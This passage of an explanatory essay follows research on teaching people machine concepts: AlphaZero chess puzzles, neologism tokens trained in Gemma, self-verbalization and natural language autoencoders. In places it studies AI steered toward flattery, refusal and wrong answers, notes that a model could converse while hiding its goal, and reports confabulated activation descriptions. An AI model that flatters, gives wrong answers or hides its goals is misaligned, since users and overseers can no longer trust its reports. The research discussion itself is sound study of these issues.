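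That pawn matters a few moves later. After some exchanges in the centre, White's queen stands on d4 and Black moves a knight to g4. White takes the knight, lets a bishop take the queen, and then takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for two pieces worth 6 in total. When human players sacrifice a queen, it is usually for an immediate gain such as checkmate. Here White goes on developing pieces, and the compensation is long-term. White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be losing without that weakness.

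In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice beside its king. The grandmaster called the pawn advance "not natural". A grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying this concept and 2 of 4 afterward.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing material are both old ideas, so only AlphaZero's way of combining them is new. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. When they mapped how the concept relates to familiar ones, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The concept therefore fits their broad definition of superhuman knowledge better than the keynote's picture of something that people cannot represent.

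### Did they learn concepts or a style?

A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's answers might start looking for stranger moves in every position. Kim described some of AlphaZero's general habits that would help a grandmaster guess its moves. AlphaZero moves the same piece repeatedly in the opening, although players learn to bring out a new piece each time, and it switches freely between the two sides of the board.

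Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but argue that elite players are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. Yet the four players together matched AlphaZero on only 13 of 52 puzzles at the start, so they had plenty of room to adjust. Kim pointed out that coaches can spend weeks or months teaching such players one new thing. If the improvement was real learning, it is impressive, but the time such teaching can take also makes a quick change of expectations a more plausible explanation.

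A control group could have helped separate the two. The researchers compared student networks trained on a concept with networks trained on random AlphaZero positions, but they describe no such comparison for people. Even with only four grandmasters, they could have tested each player on puzzles from concepts that player had not studied. If the player improved as much on those puzzles, the cause would be priming or general practice.

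The scoring also limits what the results show, because a different strong move counted as wrong. The test therefore measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than playing strength, and a player could get better at predicting AlphaZero without winning more games. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero tries to play optimally, while a human may choose a move that exploits an opponent's tiredness or lack of time.

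The study provides even less evidence about whether a new language is needed. Kim deliberately left out explanations, to avoid the failures of explanation methods, and relied on the grandmasters to "connect the dots". Schut and colleagues write that they bypassed the need for a new language by using examples, though other fields may require one. If the players did learn concepts, examples alone were enough for some of the world's best players in a game with clear rules. Schut and colleagues expect that less expert players might need a different kind of teaching.

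Outsiders can repeat only part of the work, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private. The puzzles are public, so another team could give them to a larger group of strong players, with a control group.

### Other evidence of learning from machines

People were already learning from these systems without concept vectors. Chess players had found patterns by studying AlphaZero's games, and the 2019 book *Game Changer* analysed some of them in detail. The evidence from Go covers a much larger group. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that human Go players improved after AlphaGo as they broke away from traditional strategies. Their study is better evidence that superhuman play can benefit people outside an experiment, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from new concepts and how much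 from copying good moves. A fair test of Schut and colleagues' method would therefore compare it with ordinary study of AlphaZero's games.

A later chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason for caution about what lies in M−H. It examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65 percent. The same network played much closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. Representations that differ from human ones may therefore reflect familiarity with standard positions instead of deeper knowledge. Lomasov and colleagues point out that Schut's team used only standard positions.

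Mathematics offers a different comparison. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Xu (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, found the first version of the proof he received completely unreadable. He and his colleagues prepared a clearer version before the release. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs in which they put simplicity ahead of the best possible result.

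Mathematicians can check and rework even a badly written proof one step at a time because it uses a notation they share, but Move 37 came with no such steps. The mathematicians also showed their understanding by producing a simpler version for other people to learn from, which the chess test did not require. A grandmaster could do the same by explaining one of AlphaZero's concepts well enough for another player to solve the puzzles.

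## Has a shared language been built, and who took up the idea?

Kim and her colleagues have added individual new words to language models, but they are still a long way from building a language. The words change a model's answers in the intended direction, though the experiments do not show a person using one to learn a concept that only a machine had.

In a 2025 position paper that reprints the keynote's diagram of H and M, Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding and controlling AI as a single problem of communication. They want to solve it with neologisms, new words that each carry one concept. In their view, a good word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. It also fits into ordinary sentences, where a user can negate it, strengthen it or combine it with other words.

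A new label may also prevent the familiar mistake of assuming that a network's concept matches the human one. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text, and they called it a "sentiment neuron". That name can lead readers to make this mistake, so Hewitt and colleagues would give it a separate name.

### Training one word

A language model stores each item in its vocabulary, or token, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Neologism learning changes one embedding and leaves the rest of the model alone:

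1. Add a token that appears in no existing text.
2. Put it into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer". Pair each request with a preferred answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that does not.
3. Freeze the model and adjust only the new embedding, *e*, so that the model favours the preferred answers.

The objective is to choose the *e* that minimises the average of L(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻) over the training data, where *x* is a request containing the new word, *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The loss that worked best in later experiments has two terms:

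L = −log σ(β[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)]) − log σ(β*r*(*y*⁺)).

Here *r*(*y*) is the change in the log-probability of an answer since training began, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. With β = 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39. If training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, the loss falls to 0.83. If training instead lowers the two log-probabilities by 2 and 7, the gap between the answers is the same, but the loss falls only to 1.23. The second term therefore penalizes widening the gap by making both answers less likely.

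Since nothing else changes, a request without the new word gets exactly the original model.

One of the first words conveyed the human concept of variety to a machine. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma, a small open model from Google, to guess a number from 1 to 9, it guessed 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen target, while ten truly random guesses would have a 69 percent chance. The researchers had a stronger model answer general questions several times, each time differently, and trained the word to favour each new answer over the one before. With the word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more, although the training questions came from a general collection, not this game.

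For the opposite direction, the researchers trained a word on Gemma's own ratings of what makes a "good" answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively. It refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not" good. Refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest.

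Across 50 samples of each kind, Gemma gave the "good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2. The difference is in the expected direction, but the test compares the new word only with its negation, so the ordinary word "good" might have worked as well. A person could also have read the scored answers and learned, without any new word, that Gemma gives refusals lower scores.

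### Asking a model what the word means

In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues reported the larger test in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven simple concepts in a newer Gemma model, using 2,100 examples each, and tested them on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers. Gemma normally wrote 787 words, while the short training answers averaged 90. The word for short answers closed 105 percent of that gap, which works out to answers of about 55 words.

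They also asked Gemma what each word meant, a method called self-verbalization. They were surprised that it worked, because they had never trained Gemma on descriptions of the words. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word and nearly the same questions with the word left out. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read both sets of answers and condensed them into a written instruction.

To test such a description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured Gemma's answers again, a method they call plug-in evaluation. They also tried single words that Gemma had generated as synonyms.

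| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **39%** |

The averages make the descriptions look slightly better than they are, because overshooting the target raises the score. If every score above 100 counted as 100, the new words would average 90 percent and the descriptions 78.

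A description can also pass the test without being accurate. Gemma described its word for incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". This is a poor definition, because an answer can be complete, coherent and wrong, but an instruction to ramble or reply with random words does produce wrong answers. The 83 percent also measures more than what Gemma can report about itself. A model asked to describe a word for short answers may reply briefly, and Gemini can pick up on the brevity. The researchers suspect something like this happened with the word for "like".

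#### The story of "lack"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers. The list included "absence", "no" and, more oddly, "lack". When they asked the original model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemma's tiramisu recipe, for example, became little more than a list of ingredients and the word "Repeat". The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

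The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to people but has the same effect on a model. It closed about 65 percent of the gap, while "statement", which is much easier to connect with a single sentence, closed 86 percent. The researchers themselves judged which synonyms were strange. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it meant a brief one. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so the word's effect on both does not show that it would work on machines in general.

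### Whose concepts do the words carry?

Brevity, flattery and refusal are human concepts. So are the five harder ones, such as language connected with islands, that the team took from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. On four of these five, the new word did about as well as the training answers or better. These results are evidence that people can convey concepts to a model, which was the secondary direction in the 2022 talk.

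"Lack" has limited bearing on M−H, the region that only machines can represent. Machines may be alone in associating the word with brevity, but people understand brevity too. People could also immediately recognise Gemma's "good", which began as a machine's preference.

The word that came closest to M−H was one for "likely" answers, meaning those a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. People have no everyday name for this property and could not easily judge it by reading the answers. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead.

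The word probably conveyed brevity in part, since 63 percent of those answers were also short. Hewitt and colleagues argue against this explanation because Gemma rarely wrote short answers when they asked for "likely" and "numerical" ones together. But its success on "likely" also dropped to 24 percent in that test. The better evidence is that when they asked for all three properties at once, 67 percent of the answers were likely and only 39 percent were short. The word therefore conveyed something besides length, but it did so from one machine to another, and no person had to learn it.

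### Are new words necessary?

Existing words might be enough even if humans and machines have different concepts, since people often extend their knowledge by describing a new thing at greater length. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues agree that a description may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", a speaker would have to describe one every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They concede a good deal here, because if every machine concept has an English description, people need a new vocabulary for convenience and not because English cannot express what is in M.

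For human concepts, experiments since then favour plain English. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers a schoolchild could follow. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 percent of the gap and a written instruction closed 94.8 percent. For child-friendly answers, the instruction did better, closing 85.7 percent of the gap compared with 69.2 percent for the new word.

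Machine concepts are the harder case. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which presents a method for putting a model's internal activity into ordinary English. The method trains two language models together. One turns an activation, *h*, into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation, as *ĥ*, from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², which rewards descriptions that preserve more information about the activation. Nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for, and the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

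This is the most direct challenge to the case for neologisms, because the second model can rebuild the activation only if the English text carries information about it. But a person may not be able to trust the text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions make claims about what the model has read that can be shown to be false, and that the rate does not fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gain unsupported details. Chen then trained on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, instead of a single best guess, which kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details in three model families. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural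 Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some kinds of auditing.

A deeper difficulty is that two models might use English words in their own way. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states a version of this objection. A text could single out the right activation for another model, much as "lack" produced brevity, while a human reader took it to mean something else. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports that people already misread models' written step-by-step reasoning, which also looks like ordinary English. Another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presents evidence of a further limit, that only some of a model's internal representations are ready for it to report.

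So the view that existing words suffice is stronger than it was in early 2025, but its supporters still need to show that people understand the descriptions correctly. Anyone proposing a new word would need to show that people understand it correctly too.

#### Maps and mechanisms

Other researchers would rather build a complete, exact map of a network's circuits, the small groups of connected units that do particular jobs. Hewitt and colleagues doubt anyone can do this for ever larger models. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand the worm. The comparison shows that a map may not be enough, but not that words would do better.

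Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for mapping a network's activity, split it into many separate directions. A person or another model then names each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a label that works well on one set of data may fail on another, so researchers face Kim's problem again when they choose the names.

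On the strictest version of this view, abstraction is a defect, and researchers should aim for an exact mechanical account with as little of it as possible. Hewitt and colleagues ask whether such an account would stop at circuits, single units, program code, silicon or atoms. They also object that it would let people read a machine without giving them a way to speak to it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which comes from within the field, supports their first point. Even a sparse autoencoder builds in human assumptions, such as that only a few concepts are active at once, and low-level explanations may be hard to turn into higher-level ones.

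However, neologisms do not by themselves settle the right level of abstraction, because whoever picks the preferred and rejected answers has already decided what the word will cover. For a concept in M−H, someone must first find examples of something nobody understands, as the chess team did by comparing AlphaZero's chosen and rejected lines.

### From a word to a conversation

In June 2025 Kim returned to her wish to question a system like AlphaGo. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should act as a teacher. Over a conversation of several turns, the model would work out what the user knows and misunderstands and would offer explanations to suit, and the user would gradually learn to predict the model. (*Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses similar wording for nearly the reverse, the design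 of statistical models that AI agents can read easily.)

Neologisms would name the concepts taught in these lessons. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that teaches a player a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles at the edge of the player's ability and answers questions. They suggest then testing the player on new positions. The player has learned the concept if their answers about where it applies match the machine's. This would be a better test than matching AlphaZero's moves because it would cover one concept at a time.

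Kim and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, and they acknowledge several obstacles. Models often cannot accurately explain their own behavior. Each conversation will differ, so experiments will be hard to repeat. The main obstacle is that the method depends on a cooperative model, and they concede that methods that inspect a model's internals may be a better fit for high-stakes safety work with a model that might deceive its users. Co-author Neel Nanda works on such methods. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its internal activity, so that its account has to agree with what researchers can see.

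This concession narrows Kim's claim, in a March 2023 lecture at Stanford, that the problem of conversing with machines is "a superset of solving AI safety". She had reasoned that people need a meaningful conversation with a system to discover its true goal, but a system can have such a conversation and still hide its goal.

### Who took up the idea?

Early coverage of the keynote was friendly and mostly descriptive. AIhub summarised the talk on 6 May 2022 without criticising it. Three days later TWIML AI released an interview with Kim that covered why she spoke of a "language" rather than a set of principles or a basic understanding. Christopher Manning, who introduced Kim's Stanford lecture in 2023, said he found the theme "especially appealing as an NLP person" (NLP is the study of how computers process human language). He described it as communication through "higher level human interpretable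 languages", which sounds closer to English than what Kim had in mind in 2022. Hosts are usually polite when introducing a speaker, so his remarks are weak evidence of whether he accepted her argument.

Little independent research responds to the talk itself. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) cite it alongside the chess study and encourage readers to look at the idea that people need new language and mental abstractions to understand machines. They give this two sentences in their limitations section and say it is separate from their own concern, whether explanations are true to the model. They are wary of models that explain themselves, because developers train them on explanations by people who cannot see how the model works. Plug-in evaluation partly addresses this worry, since it checks a description against behaviour.

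Kim and her collaborators have done most of the work that directly develops the idea. She co-authored the chess study, the position paper, the October 2025 experiments and the proposal for agentic interpretability. Outside researchers have mainly responded to these papers.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, at Columbia University, studied neologisms as a way to control a model with little training. Each new word required 4,096 trainable numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for the fine-tuning method they tested, and the words performed better. However, they had not searched for the best fine-tuning settings, and their fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space. Combining words, one of the main reasons for having them, worked less well. When a request included both new words, the score for child-friendly answers fell from 69.2 to 23.4 percent. The model also coined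 terms such as "poornessily" when asked about a new word. The researchers suspect these were failed attempts to produce the new word itself, so they are weak evidence of a machine vocabulary.

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same technique, which they relate to earlier work on compressing prompts. They train a token for each behaviour, and then another that means "and". The "and" token works on combinations it was not trained on, including some with behaviours that were missing from its training. This may solve the problem the Columbia team ran into. But they train each behaviour token to reproduce the model's response to a written English instruction, so the method starts from concepts people can already state.

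Two philosophical works go further into Kim's question. In *Position: Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025), a talk at a workshop on human–AI alignment, Ayonrinde proposed using a model's representations to teach people new concepts, either before they read an explanation or through a question-and-answer exchange. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the sets of human and machine concepts from the chess study and the position paper and divides M−H, the machine concepts that humans lack, in two. Some are merely unfamiliar, and people could learn them with effort or a good explanation. Others, called alien concepts, are ones people could never understand. If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability may fail. The hopeful alternative is a conjecture that people can understand everything important in such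 a model's behaviour, or, in a weaker version, most of it. The paper contains no argument for either version, only a call for others to state them precisely and try to prove them.
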